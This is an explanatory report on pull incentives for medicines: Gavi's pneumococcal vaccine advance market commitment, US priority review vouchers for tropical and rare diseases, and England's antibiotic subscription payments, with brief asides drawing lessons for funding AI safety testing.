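The pilot opened to companies in 2009. Kremer and colleagues, three economists who helped design it, describe its terms. A company had to sign a ten-year contract to supply 73 eligible countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi paid most of that price from its general budget, and the countries made a small contribution. In return, the company received a share of the $1.5 billion fund equal to the number of doses it promised per year divided by 200 million, the yearly need the designers had projected.

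In the first tender, in 2010, the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That earned each company 30/200 (15%) of the fund, or $225 million. The subsidy added $3.50 to the price of early doses, so a company received $7.00 a dose for about the first 64 million doses it sold and at most $3.50 a dose after that. The subsidy averaged $0.75 a dose over the full contract of 300 million doses.

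A simpler scheme would have added $3.50 to the price of every dose until the fund ran out. Kremer and colleagues point out that a sole supplier could then collect the entire fund without expanding. At $3.50 a dose, $1.5 billion covers about 429 million doses. A company making 30 million doses a year would collect all of it in a little over 14 years, and one making 200 million would collect the same amount in just over two. Under the pilot's rule, a company that stayed at 30 million doses a year got only $225 million, and each extra million doses of yearly capacity was worth another $7.5 million.

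The buyers promised less than the word "commitment" suggests. Donors' pledges to the subsidy fund were legally binding, and the World Bank backed them with its own balance sheet. But companies received the subsidy only on doses that countries actually ordered, and Gavi still had to raise the money for the basic price. Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned from the consultancy, found that the contracts guaranteed companies only 6% of their value. GSK and Pfizer both said such a small guarantee made almost no difference to their decisions. But three of the four manufacturers Dalberg interviewed considered the donors' binding pledges essential, although they would have preferred guaranteed purchases.

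### Near and distant targets

Economists first proposed advance commitments mainly for products that were far from being developed, such as a malaria vaccine, but pneumococcal vaccine was much closer. Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, had sold one in the United States since 2000. It did not cover several of the strains that matter most in Africa and South-East Asia, but vaccines that did were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. The pilot therefore mainly tested whether donors could get companies to build enough capacity, rather than whether they could get them to invent a new vaccine.

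A funder faces different problems in the two cases. With a distant target, the companies know more than the funder about whether the science will work. With a near target, published trials tell the funder that the product works, but the companies know more about what it costs to make. The funder can also describe a near product accurately. For a distant one, Kremer and colleagues suggest adding a market test by making countries pay part of the price. In a formal model of such commitments, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, conclude that the best design depends heavily on how far the product has got. (For AI, a repeat of the novice trial would be a near target, and a test for a danger that nobody can yet measure would be a distant one.)

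The pilot had little effect on research, as one would expect with a near target. Boston Consulting Group evaluated it for Gavi in 2015 and found that it had hardly influenced when new vaccines won approval. Dalberg carried out the most recent full evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). None of the five manufacturers Dalberg interviewed thought the commitment had noticeably sped up its work on new vaccines.

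The pilot did encourage more modest product development. GSK and Pfizer each developed four-dose vials of their vaccines, which are cheaper and take up less refrigerated space. This required new formulations, clinical studies and new WHO approval. One company told the evaluators that it probably would not have invested in this without the commitment.

### Supply and lives saved

Deliveries to the eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year from 2016. By the end of 2020, 60 of the 73 countries had introduced the vaccine and the pilot had supplied 1.16 billion doses. Gavi counts more than 215 million children immunised by the end of 2019. That year, coverage in the countries it supports passed the world average for the first time (49% against 48%). The vaccine reached poor countries about a year after its first approvals, compared with an average of seven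 years for vaccines such as those against rotavirus and human papillomavirus.

It is harder to tell how much of this would have happened without the pilot. GSK and Pfizer together invested about $500 million in production, but they had planned at least some of the expansion before the launch. GSK seems to have started planning a large factory in Singapore before discussions of the commitment began, but it told the 2021 evaluators that the commitment had given it the confidence to invest.

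Supply also fell short in the early years. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), a briefing by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), puts the shortfall at up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. This delayed the vaccine in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million newborns without access to it. MSF argues that the companies built only enough capacity to meet their contracts, and that the forecasts behind those contracts were too low.

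GSK and Pfizer told the evaluators that Gavi and UNICEF, which bought the doses on Gavi's behalf, kept overestimating how much countries would order and how soon. The companies had to hold unsold stock and came to rely on their own forecasts. Shipments fell below the planned volume in every year to 2020 except 2011, when they exceeded it. The shortfalls were partly due to GSK's production problems and partly because many countries started using the vaccine late. Forecasts matter more in an advance commitment than in ordinary purchasing, because the scheme relies on companies believing that the demand will be there.

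Kremer and colleagues give an estimate of 700,000 lives saved by the vaccine. They calculate that, at the initial prices, each year of healthy life saved cost only $83. Both figures compare the vaccine with no vaccine, so they do not show what the commitment added. Gavi had already decided in 2006 to offer pneumococcal vaccine, and the WHO recommended it in 2007 for all countries with high child mortality.

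Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows when the vaccine would have arrived otherwise, or at what price. They argue that the vaccine is so valuable that the pilot was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it sped up adoption. This is a good argument for spending the money on pneumococcal vaccine but a weaker one for using an advance commitment, because the donors could have given Gavi the same $1.5 billion to buy vaccine in the usual way.

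### The comparison with rotavirus vaccine

To estimate what the commitment itself achieved, Kremer and colleagues compared pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide and tracked that ratio from the year the vaccine came out. Gavi countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine.

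They then calculated how many fewer children would have received pneumococcal vaccine if Gavi countries had caught up at the slower pace. For each year t from the second to the tenth after introduction, they took

(Pₜ − Rₜ) × Wₜ × Nₜ

and added up the results. Pₜ and Rₜ are the ratios for pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccine, Wₜ is worldwide coverage with pneumococcal vaccine, and Nₜ is the number of children under one in Gavi countries. The total is 67 million children. With three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, the slower pace would have cost more than 12 million healthy years.

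The 2021 evaluation for Gavi made a similar comparison using lives saved. It estimated that pneumococcal vaccine saved 752,000 lives over 11 years. The figure would have been 288,000 if coverage had grown only as fast as it did for rotavirus vaccine, and 346,000 if it had grown only as fast as it did for the vaccine against Hib, another cause of childhood meningitis. The difference is more than 400,000 lives in either case, but the evaluators warned that the comparison was very imperfect.

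The main problem with comparing the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines is that rotavirus vaccine was scarce. People involved in the rollout told the evaluators that some countries had asked for both vaccines and introduced the pneumococcal one because it was the only one they could get. Kremer and colleagues treat the worse rotavirus shortages as a sign that the commitment made companies expand production faster. That may be partly right, but rotavirus vaccine could also have been scarce for reasons that a commitment would not have changed.

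The two rollouts also affected each other. One interviewee said a country had put pneumococcal vaccine first partly because its health service would have struggled to introduce two vaccines at once. Where that happened, the comparison counts a delay to rotavirus vaccine as a benefit of the commitment. Kremer and colleagues had few better vaccines to compare against, since most of the others Gavi was introducing at the time were either old or not widely used in rich countries. Still, the commitment's true effect is probably smaller than the gap of more than 400,000 lives.

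Most national officials interviewed in seven countries had never heard of the commitment. They introduced the vaccine because pneumococcal disease killed many children, Gavi and the WHO encouraged them to, and doses were available. The commitment helped make doses available, so it may have influenced even officials who were unaware of it.

The commitment's price clearly made a difference in Indonesia, which had been paying nearly $20 a dose and had postponed a national programme. As the pilot was ending, the government changed its rules so it could buy the vaccine through UNICEF at $2.90 a dose, and then began vaccinating nationwide.

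### Did the donors pay too much?

MSF argues that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, and that the pilot mainly subsidised two large companies already in the business. Pfizer received $698 million and GSK $540 million, together about 82% of the fund. The designers set the price without good information about the companies' costs, and Pfizer and GSK lowered it by only about 15% over the following decade. Countries that become too rich to qualify for Gavi's help may struggle to afford the vaccine. MSF wants future buyers to require manufacturers to disclose their costs and share their technology with producers in developing countries.

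Dalberg's 2013 conclusions partly support this criticism. Dalberg judged that a company would need a return of between 10% and 20% to take part, and in most of its scenarios the companies earned at least that. A company with low production costs could have reached that range without a subsidy by selling 750 million doses at $3.50 each, while one with high costs would have needed at least $4.00 a dose. The donors wanted both GSK and Pfizer to take part, so that supply would not depend on one company, and they wanted the same price ceiling for everybody. A price high enough for the company with higher costs was likely to be generous to the other.

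The designers' reply is that paying too little would have been a much worse mistake than paying too much. If donors overpay, they waste some money, but if they underpay, the companies may refuse and children get no vaccine. Kremer and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the price of $3.50 with one of $2.00. Let h be the years of healthy life that donors could save per dollar by spending the money on something else. The lower price is better only if the chance that it drives the companies away is below

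1.50h / (0.063 − 3.55h)

The top line is the health that donors could buy elsewhere with the $1.50 they save on each dose. The bottom line is the health lost if there is no dose, minus the health that the dose's full cost of $3.55 could have bought elsewhere. That cost includes subsidy and delivery, less the country's contribution.

If the best alternative use of the money costs $1,638 per healthy year, the WHO's threshold for "highly cost-effective" in these countries, donors should accept no more than a 1.5% risk of refusal. If the alternative costs $150, they should accept a risk of up to 25%. The pneumococcal vaccine cost only $83 per healthy year, so donors plausibly had other options at around $150. The argument for a generous price is sound, but it depends heavily on what else donors could have bought.

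Designers also could not be sure that even $3.50 was enough. Using the information designers had at the time, Dalberg estimated a 60% chance that a high-cost company would accept that price. A company's lowest acceptable price can be well above its production cost, because it has to pay for new factories and may fear that richer countries will demand a discount too. When Kremer and colleagues wrote, poorer countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more per dose, and the US government was paying $137.

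Even so, they concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less. Both took part although one probably had much higher costs, and both carried on when the price fell to about $3. Their carrying on is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both had built their factories by then and buyers could press them to accept a lower price.

### The specification and the third supplier

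When a funder pays for any product that meets a written specification, companies have a reason to influence the specification. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a nearly finished product have the most to gain from lobbying, and may push for terms that fit it and exclude rival products. Politicians may also favour near targets, because a distant one might produce results only after they have left office. Once donors have set money aside for one disease, the people working out the details tend to care more about getting the product out than about saving money. One remedy would be for several groups to design commitments for different products and compete for the funds.

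This was a general warning, and Dalberg did not find that such lobbying had distorted the pneumococcal specification. The public health experts and industry representatives it interviewed thought the specification was appropriate, and several praised it for requiring an effective vaccine while leaving room for cheaper producers. The specification did cause delays over multi-dose vials without preservatives, because health workers had little experience using them safely.

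The donors had counted on a third company to bring prices down, but the Serum Institute of India, which was expected to enter the market around 2015, did not do so until 2020, after eight or nine years of clinical trials. According to MSF, Serum's executive director had predicted long before then that there would be "maybe a few crumbs left for us". Serum received $75 million, or 5% of the fund, for promising 100 million doses over ten years.

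Serum had also received a grant from the Gates Foundation, on condition that it supply an agreed volume at an agreed price. Its vaccine therefore had both push and pull funding, and the evaluators could not separate their effects. Kremer and colleagues think Gavi may have helped attract Serum by keeping back part of the fund for later tenders. Committing the money sooner might have protected more children in the meantime. Keeping money back is riskier still when the target is distant, because it reduces the reward for the first developer to succeed.

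Serum charged $2.00 a dose, about a third less than its rivals. The subsidy gave companies little reason to undercut each other, because each company's share of the fund depended on the volume it promised, not on its price. The top-up always raised the payment to $7.00 a dose, so a company that charged less got its share faster but didn't get a larger one. By the end of 2020, Uzbekistan was the only Gavi-supported country that had adopted Serum's vaccine, though Kenya and Kyrgyzstan had asked to switch by August 2021.

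The supply contracts run until 2029, but publications from the past two years discuss the vaccine market more than the pilot's effect on it. The *Pneumococcal Vaccine Scorecard* (2025), from the campaign group Stop Pneumonia, lists a fourth large supplier, Merck, and new vaccines in development at Biological E and Inventprise. The group's *SECURE PCV What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) gives coverage in 2024 as 88% in South-East Asia and 65% in Africa, but only 23% in the Western Pacific. Its *The promise of reduced dose pneumococcal vaccination for children* calls the vaccine the most expensive in childhood programmes and says it cost Gavi $4 billion between 2009 and 2020, more than any other vaccine.

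### Advance purchases of Covid-19 vaccines

When the pilot ended in 2020, the donors split the remaining money, about $200 million, between Gavi's pneumococcal programme and COVAX, the international scheme that bought Covid-19 vaccines for poorer countries. COVAX had its own advance market commitment, and MSF worried that it would repeat the pilot's mistakes on price. According to the 2021 evaluation for Gavi, COVAX made separate deals with individual manufacturers, whereas the pneumococcal pilot had offered the same terms to any company that met the specification. Covid-19 vaccines were also so scarce that the WHO allocated particular products to countries, while countries in the pneumococcal pilot had chosen for themselves. Manufacturers supplying COVAX could therefore be more confident of selling their doses, but COVAX had to decide which companies to back, a choice that an open commitment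 largely avoids.

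## Did priority review vouchers bring new drugs for neglected diseases?

Advance commitments need donors' money, but the reward that the US Congress created for tropical disease medicines in 2007 needed no budget. A company that wins approval for such a medicine receives a priority review voucher, which shortens the government review of a different drug by about four months. The company can use the voucher itself or sell it, and one buyer paid $350 million. Duke University academics David Ridley, Henry Grabowski and Jeffery Moe proposed the idea in 2006, according to RAPS's *Regulatory explainer*.

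Vouchers probably helped at least two tropical medicines win approval, but little evidence suggests that they led companies to run many more large trials. Five of the first 14 vouchers went to drugs that patients in poorer countries had already been taking for at least a decade.

### How a company earns and uses a voucher

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) awards the voucher when it approves a drug or vaccine against a disease on an official list. The list includes malaria, tuberculosis, cholera and more than 20 others. The health secretary can add any infectious disease that has no significant market in rich countries and mainly affects poor people, as GAO's *Drug Development* (2020) explains. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

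The product must also qualify for priority review on its own merits, for example by offering a major advance over existing treatments. It must contain at least one active ingredient that the FDA has not approved before, but a drug can be eligible even if other countries have used it for decades.

The FDA normally aims to review a new drug within ten months, or six for a priority review. A voucher gives any one drug the six-month target, even if it would not otherwise qualify. Its holder must give the FDA 90 days' notice and pay an extra fee. *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley, 2017) reports a fee of $2.7 million. Since 2014 companies have been able to resell a voucher any number of times. A voucher does not guarantee approval. Novartis used the first one for its drug Ilaris, and the FDA rejected the application.

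Ridley says a few months can be worth so much because the company starts earning sooner, gets more months of sales before its patent expires, and may reach the market ahead of a rival. Gilead used a voucher that had cost it $290 million on the HIV drug Biktarvy, which brought in $10.4 billion in 2022. Gosnell, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases*, put four months of such sales at about $3.5 billion. Few drugs sell that well, and revenue is not profit, but the difference between those sales and the voucher's price shows why a large company might bid for one.

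### Why the price keeps changing

Only a few drugs are worth speeding up at such a cost, so the price of a voucher depends on how many vouchers are for sale. Suppose faster review is worth $300 million to one company, $200 million to another, $100 million to a third and $50 million to a fourth. A single voucher would sell for between $200 million and $300 million, because the second company would bid up to $200 million. With three for sale, the price would fall to between $50 million and $100 million, because the sellers would need the third company to buy one.

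Congress has increased the supply of vouchers twice, by extending eligibility to drugs for rare childhood diseases in 2012 and to medicines against biological, chemical and nuclear threats in 2016. The FDA had awarded 31 vouchers by September 2019, mostly for children's diseases and only 11 for tropical ones. All vouchers give the same right, so each one awarded for a childhood disease reduces the value of one earned for a malaria drug. A company starting a ten-year project therefore cannot know what its voucher will be worth at the end.

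BioMarin made the first voucher sale in 2014, for $67 million, and AbbVie paid the record $350 million a year later, according to Proskauer's *BridgeBio transaction reflects healthy market for FDA priority review vouchers*. As more vouchers appeared, the price settled at around $100 million. Endpoints News' *Priority review voucher updates* lists a sale for $105 million in May 2024.

Congress then let the children's programme lapse at the end of 2024. With fewer new vouchers expected, the price rose to $150 million (BioSpace's *Priority review vouchers by the numbers*). In January 2026, Pharmaceutical Technology reported that Jazz Pharmaceuticals had sold a voucher for $200 million. Fierce Pharma's *priority review voucher* page lists sales at $205 million in February and $180 million in April.

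Congress has since renewed the children's programme, and investment in companies working on rare diseases has increased (Everson, 2026, *A rare opportunity*). Voucher prices have still stayed high. Denali Therapeutics agreed to sell a voucher for $195 million in June (RTTNews, *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*), and Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $190 million in November. Sellers do not always keep the whole price, and Egetis and Jazz each had to give up about half.

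### Did companies develop more tropical medicines?

A voucher's value to a company depends on the company's chance of earning it. *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development* (Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues, 2022) cites an 11.8% chance that a drug entering human trials will win approval. At that stage, a $100 million voucher is worth about $12 million on average, and even one at the record price is worth only about $41 million. Both figures would be lower if they accounted for the years of waiting. Aerts and colleagues use an estimate of about $2.6 billion for the cost of developing a new drug, though Ridley cites evidence that drugs for infectious diseases cost less to develop than others.

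A company registering a drug already in use abroad has to assemble existing data and apply, so its costs are low and its chance of success is high. The voucher therefore gives companies a strong reason to register existing drugs but only a weak one to invent new ones.

The most favourable study is by Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), researchers at the FDA. In *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, they used a commercial database that follows drug projects from early laboratory work to launch, and counted 523 new projects for eligible diseases after the scheme began. Between 2000–2006 and 2007–2016, the average number of new projects a year rose from 21 to 53 for the most common diseases and from 2 to 12 for rarer ones.

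Research on other infectious diseases also grew, so Kerr and colleagues tested whether the number of tropical disease projects had grown more. It had, but the difference was clearly statistically significant only for the less common diseases, and barely significant for malaria and tuberculosis. The number of new projects jumped in 2009, when the FDA awarded the first voucher, and in 2016, after several vouchers sold for high prices. It also jumped in 2013, which the researchers could not explain. They were not completely confident in their statistical model. By the time of the study, 445 of the 523 projects had failed or not yet reached human trials.

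Jain and colleagues found much less change in a 2017 study that Gosnell and colleagues summarise. Companies began first human trials of 32 new products for neglected tropical diseases between 2000 and 2007, and of 34 between 2008 and 2014. Because the second period was a year shorter, the yearly rate rose from 4.0 to 4.9. But trials for other diseases grew faster, so the share of first human trials that were for neglected tropical diseases fell from 1.9% to 1.5%.

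Aerts and colleagues used the most careful design. Companies that want a voucher must register their trials in the US registry. If vouchers work, trials for eligible diseases should increase more there than in other countries' registries. To allow for general growth in each registry, the study also followed four conditions that do not qualify: heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke. In simplified form, it estimated

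(E₁ − N₁) − (E₂ − N₂)

where E is the change in the yearly number of trials for an eligible disease once it qualified, N is the change for an ineligible one, 1 stands for the US registry and 2 for the others.

Using 13,803 trials from 2005 to 2019, Aerts and colleagues estimated that voucher eligibility added 0.41 trials a year per disease, with a standard error of 0.40. They concluded that the scheme had no impact, but their data don't support so firm a conclusion. The plausible range runs from about 0.4 fewer trials a year to 1.2 more, and eligible diseases averaged only about three trials a year each in the US registry, so the study could have missed an increase of a third. For most of the diseases, it also had only two years of data from before the scheme.

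Both studies could be right, because they count different things. Kerr and colleagues included laboratory projects, whereas Aerts and colleagues counted only phase 2 and 3 trials, which cost far more. A voucher worth $12 million on average might persuade a company to start a cheap project but not to pay for an expensive trial. Charitable money may also explain some of the early growth. The Gates Foundation was increasing its spending in the same years, and neither study adjusts for that. But Gosnell and colleagues estimate that the foundation provided about 5% of research spending on a sample of 13 eligible drugs, which seems too little to explain a doubling of projects. They conclude that a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

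Vouchers for rare children's diseases may have worked a little better. *Rare Pediatric PRV Program Not Linked to Uptick in New Drugs* (Brennan, 2019) reports a Harvard study that found no increase in the number of drugs starting trials. However, drugs in first-phase trials became more likely to reach the second phase than drugs for rare adult diseases. Companies can charge very high prices for drugs for rare children's diseases, so a voucher adds to an existing market instead of making up for the lack of one.

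GAO questioned seven companies that had earned, bought or used a voucher. Six called vouchers one factor among several in their decisions about which drugs to develop, and one called them pivotal. GAO warns that these seven do not represent the industry, and the companies also had an obvious interest in keeping the programme.

### Vouchers for old drugs

*Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) reviewed all 14 tropical disease vouchers that the FDA awarded up to 2024. It reports that the FDA approved the products a median of 8.7 years (9.7 in the detailed results) after they were first approved or used in a country where the disease is common. That median cannot cover all 14 products, because seven had no clear record of earlier use in such a country. It mainly reflects five old drugs, including nifurtimox and benznidazole, which had each been in use for about 50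 years.

The review has no comparison group, so it cannot show which products would have appeared without vouchers. Some of the early awards were bound to go to existing drugs, because a new one takes more than a decade to develop. But the FDA was still approving older drugs ten years or more into the scheme: benznidazole in 2017, triclabendazole in 2019 and nifurtimox in 2020.

Critics most often cite the case of miltefosine, which treats the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. A WHO programme and the company Asta Medica developed it in the 1990s, partly with public money, and India approved it in 2002. The Canadian company Paladin Labs bought the drug for $8.5 million in 2008. Paladin and its offshoot Knight Therapeutics applied for US approval using existing studies, and the FDA approved the drug in 2014. Knight sold the resulting voucher to Gilead for $125 million, almost 15 times what Paladin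 had paid for the drug.

Patients gained little from the sale of the miltefosine voucher. Goh and colleagues found that it had no discernible effect on shortages or price differences between countries. A course of miltefosine costs about $48,000 at the US wholesale price and $1.33 in Pakistan. Health programmes in Asia have faced minimum orders of up to 200,000 capsules. Ridley told Gosnell and colleagues that this voucher was wasted, but that he could think of no other case in which most of the value had gone to the company instead of patients.

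Benznidazole, which Roche introduced in 1971, treats Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in Latin America. After the US government made Chagas eligible for a voucher, several parties raced to register benznidazole. Martin Shkreli hoped to rescue the struggling company KaloBios by buying rights to the drug, which KaloBios had done nothing to develop, but his plan failed. Chemo Research, working with two non-profit groups, won the voucher in 2017 and later sold it to Novo Nordisk for an undisclosed sum.

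Chemo's parent company and one of the non-profits had agreed to spend half of their profits from the sale on charitable work, including access to the drug. About 300,000 people in the United States carry the infection, but the number obtaining benznidazole there rose only from under 5 a month to 13. The manufacturer's voucher did not solve other problems with access. Doctors had no clear treatment guidelines, prescriptions were slow to arrive, and uninsured patients faced high bills.

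That agreement was voluntary. The law does not require a company to supply the countries where a disease is common, or to charge a price that patients there can afford. PaxVax, which specialised in vaccines for Western travellers, earned a voucher for the cholera vaccine Vaxchora and sold the voucher for $290 million. Vaxchora was the first cholera vaccine with a US licence, but it was a new version of one that had sold poorly in Europe in the 1990s. Two other oral cholera vaccines were already in use around the world.

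### Two medicines that vouchers helped

Moxidectin is the best evidence that a voucher can finance a medicine that might otherwise have stalled. It treats river blindness, a parasitic disease that threatens about 185 million people. Vets had used it for decades, but nobody had registered it for human use. A WHO programme had been developing it with the drug's owner, which withdrew in 2011. A small non-profit, Medicines Development for Global Health, then took over.

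The Global Health Investment Fund put in $13 million because the non-profit expected to win a voucher, and the money helped pay for meeting regulatory standards and preparing the FDA application. The two partners contributed $15 million each, and the departed company had probably spent about $20 million, so the expected voucher attracted roughly a fifth of the total funding. Small teams often cannot afford to wait for a reward, but this one could raise money in advance because the drug was close to approval and the voucher would be easy to sell.

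The FDA approved moxidectin in 2018, and its non-profit developer sold its priority review voucher to Novo Nordisk the next year. The partners had hoped to spend the proceeds on getting the drug to patients. But the WHO's quality-approval process, which most international buyers rely on, required extensive further trials. The money left after repaying investors helped pay for those trials and could not subsidise wide access. Gosnell and colleagues found that no moxidectin had shipped by 2023.

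The tuberculosis drug bedaquiline has reached far more people. An unnamed source at its developer, Janssen, told Ridley and his co-authors that some colleagues had wanted to drop the drug after phase 2 trials and invest in something more profitable. Its supporters could point to the value of a voucher, and the project continued. Health services in more than 150 countries have since received about 800,000 courses. Charities and the US government also helped fund the drug, so its success isn't due to the voucher alone. But if the insider's account is right, this one drug could make up for several wasted vouchers.

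Even for bedaquiline, price mattered more than the voucher once the drug was on the market. Stop TB's Global Drug Facility, a bulk buyer, negotiated a price cut that Gosnell and colleagues expected to raise yearly use from about 31 to about 150 courses per 1,000 cases.

### Proposals for reform

Aerts and colleagues would refuse vouchers for any product already licensed outside the United States. This rule would have excluded miltefosine, and it would make each voucher worth more by reducing the number in circulation. But it could also do harm by giving companies a reason to delay launching new drugs in poorer countries until the FDA had approved them. Ridley's version avoids this by allowing vouchers for drugs already on sale abroad if the company certifies that it has carried out new clinical research since the 2007 law. Moxidectin would qualify under Ridley's rule, but an application assembled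 from old studies would not.

Gosnell and colleagues think few old drugs remain for companies to register this way. But each disease the government adds to the list could create a new opportunity, as Chagas did.

Aerts and colleagues and Ridley both want companies to submit a plan for getting the product to patients. Goh and colleagues would repeal the scheme. Failing that, they suggest making vouchers conditional on affordable prices and on registration in the countries where the disease is common, and requiring companies to disclose more about how they use the proceeds. Gosnell and colleagues also mention tying a voucher's value to the medicine's benefit to society. Every voucher now shortens review by the same four months, whether the company earned it with a breakthrough against malaria or a 50-year-old drug for a few hundred patients.

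Vouchers also place a burden on the FDA that does not appear in any budget. The agency has to complete some reviews faster than it otherwise would, and it cannot predict which of its divisions will need extra staff, according to RAPS's *FDA calls for end to priority review vouchers*. Ridley responds that a steady flow of vouchers would make planning easier. Four vouchers a year would bring in about $11 million in extra fees, enough for around 22 reviewers. More vouchers would also lower the price of each one, which would weaken the incentive.

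### Narrow definitions under the Orphan Drug Act

Companies can game an older US scheme, the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, in a different way. The Act gives the developer of a drug for a rare disease the exclusive right to sell the drug for that use for seven years (FDA Law Blog's *The Value of Priority Review Vouchers* (2020)). A disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A cancer with 300,000 patients would not qualify, but two genetic subtypes with 150,000 patients each might. Critics call dividing a disease this way "salami slicing". The FDA tries to limit it by asking companies to show why the drug would not suit patients outside the subtype.

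Dividing diseases more finely can make medical sense, since a drug may work against only one subtype. That makes abuse hard to identify from the outside. Tropical vouchers are less exposed to this problem because the government names the eligible diseases itself. Their weak point is the definition of a new drug, and companies exploited that instead. (A scheme that rewarded AI testing by category of risk would need to guard both definitions.)

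### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced another voucher, which has little in common with the 2007 scheme except its name. It promised a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. FDA officials chose products they judged to serve national priorities, such as affordable prices, domestic manufacturing or large unmet medical needs, rather than rewarding companies for developing drugs for neglected diseases.

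Companies cannot sell or transfer these vouchers, according to the tracking site *Priority Review Voucher Watch*. The vouchers therefore have no market price, and a small developer cannot use one to raise money the way the makers of moxidectin did with theirs. Early recipients included bedaquiline for young children with drug-resistant tuberculosis, but also the obesity drugs Wegovy and orforglipron, which already had ample commercial backing.

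Critics objected to how the FDA chose the recipients. Congress wrote the eligibility rules for the older vouchers, whereas the FDA set out the new programme's criteria in a staff manual. The consumer group CSPI (2026) complained that these criteria were vague and that the FDA did so only in January 2026, after choosing 18 of the 22 drugs. CSPI also objected to using political goals such as lower prices as criteria, because the FDA has traditionally judged drugs only on safety and effectiveness. Others suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices.

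By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the programme's 22 drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. But the agency had awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May. On November 12 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. One of its sources said the agency still accepted applications but did not act on them. The health department denied that the programme was over, and a spokesperson said the FDA was using comments from a public hearing in June to refine the pilot. Nine drugs remained in the programme, and FDA career scientists had taken back control of their review schedules.

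## What happened when governments paid for antibiotics and biodefence drugs to be available?

A priority review voucher rewards a company once, when the FDA approves its drug. The company then has little reason to keep making the drug if hardly anyone buys it. This is a problem for antibiotics for resistant infections and vaccines against biological weapons, which governments need on hand but hope to use very little. Similarly, a team that can test AI systems for a rare danger has to exist before anyone needs it.

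England pays a fixed yearly fee for access to two such antibiotics, however much its hospitals use. A regular fee for keeping a product or capacity ready is called an availability payment, or subscription. The fee has given hospitals access to both drugs, but it is too early to tell whether such fees lead companies to develop new ones. The United States has relied more on buying vaccines and treatments for an emergency stockpile. The largest early contract in the American programme ended when a vaccine failed, and two decades later the country still depends on one company for anthrax vaccine.

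### Why a reserve antibiotic earns so little

An antibiotic that doctors keep in reserve may sell very little for years before resistance to other drugs makes it essential. Woods explains in *Antimicrobial drug pricing* that if health services pay by volume, early revenue may be too low to encourage companies to invest in research.

Suppose a company spends £8 million a year keeping an antibiotic on the market, and 400 patients a year need it at £5,000 each. The company takes in £2 million a year and loses £6 million. Ten years later, resistance may have spread and 4,000 patients a year may need the drug. Sales would then bring in £20 million a year, but the company would already have lost £60 million and might have closed. A yearly fee of £10 million would cover its costs from the start.

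A fixed fee also removes the company's reason to push sales. When hospitals pay by the dose, the company earns more if doctors prescribe more, and more prescribing speeds up resistance. Under a fixed fee, an extra course of treatment earns the company nothing and still costs money to make. This gives the company a reason to undersupply the drug, so the contract has to require delivery.

The American company Achaogen won US approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Approval is normally the point at which a drug starts to pay for itself, but Achaogen still had to cover the cost of making and selling a drug that few patients needed. *Exploring the views of infection consultants in England*, a study of what specialists think of the English scheme, notes that only 41 new antimicrobials were in clinical trials in 2020. (Antimicrobials include antibiotics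 and drugs against other microbes, such as fungi.)

### England's two-drug pilot

In July 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England began paying subscriptions for Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol. Each contract was worth up to £10 million a year for three years, extendable to ten, according to *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives*. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on whether treatments are worth their cost, said only patients with severe resistant infections and few or no other options would receive the drugs.

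NICE wanted to base the fee on how much each drug would improve the health of the whole population. In *Assessing the Value of New Antimicrobials*, Woods, Kearns and colleagues (2024) describe how they tried to estimate this with computer models, national surveillance data and expert judgement. They first had to predict which patients would get the drugs. To compare the drugs with alternatives, they used data on which bacteria were susceptible to each one. The estimates were extremely uncertain, even though both drugs already had regulatory approval.

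After workshops with companies, doctors and academics, NICE concluded that the economic methods needed more development and that the NHS needed better surveillance data. For the expanded scheme, it replaced the estimate of health gains with a simpler points system.

Both drugs existed before the pilot, so it could only encourage investment in later drugs, by showing that the NHS was willing to pay. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by members of the UK Parliament, calls the subscription model "world-leading" but finds that the wider national plan made very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people. That finding is weak evidence about the subscription's effect, because doctors reserve both drugs for a small group of patients.

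### A points system for later drugs

To qualify for the expanded, UK-wide scheme, a drug must work against a microbe on a WHO priority list. According to NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, the company must also accept the standard contract, show that it is financially sound and meet environmental standards for its factories. The drug must have received UK approval since the last round or be close to receiving it, although the 2024 round was also open to drugs that had met the pilot's criteria.

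NICE then convenes a panel of experts to score the evidence, and the score determines the fee. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* reports that the panel uses 17 criteria in three weighted groups: the drug's effectiveness and the need for it, its pharmacological advantages, and its benefits to the health system.

| Share of maximum score | Yearly fee from England |
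|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million |
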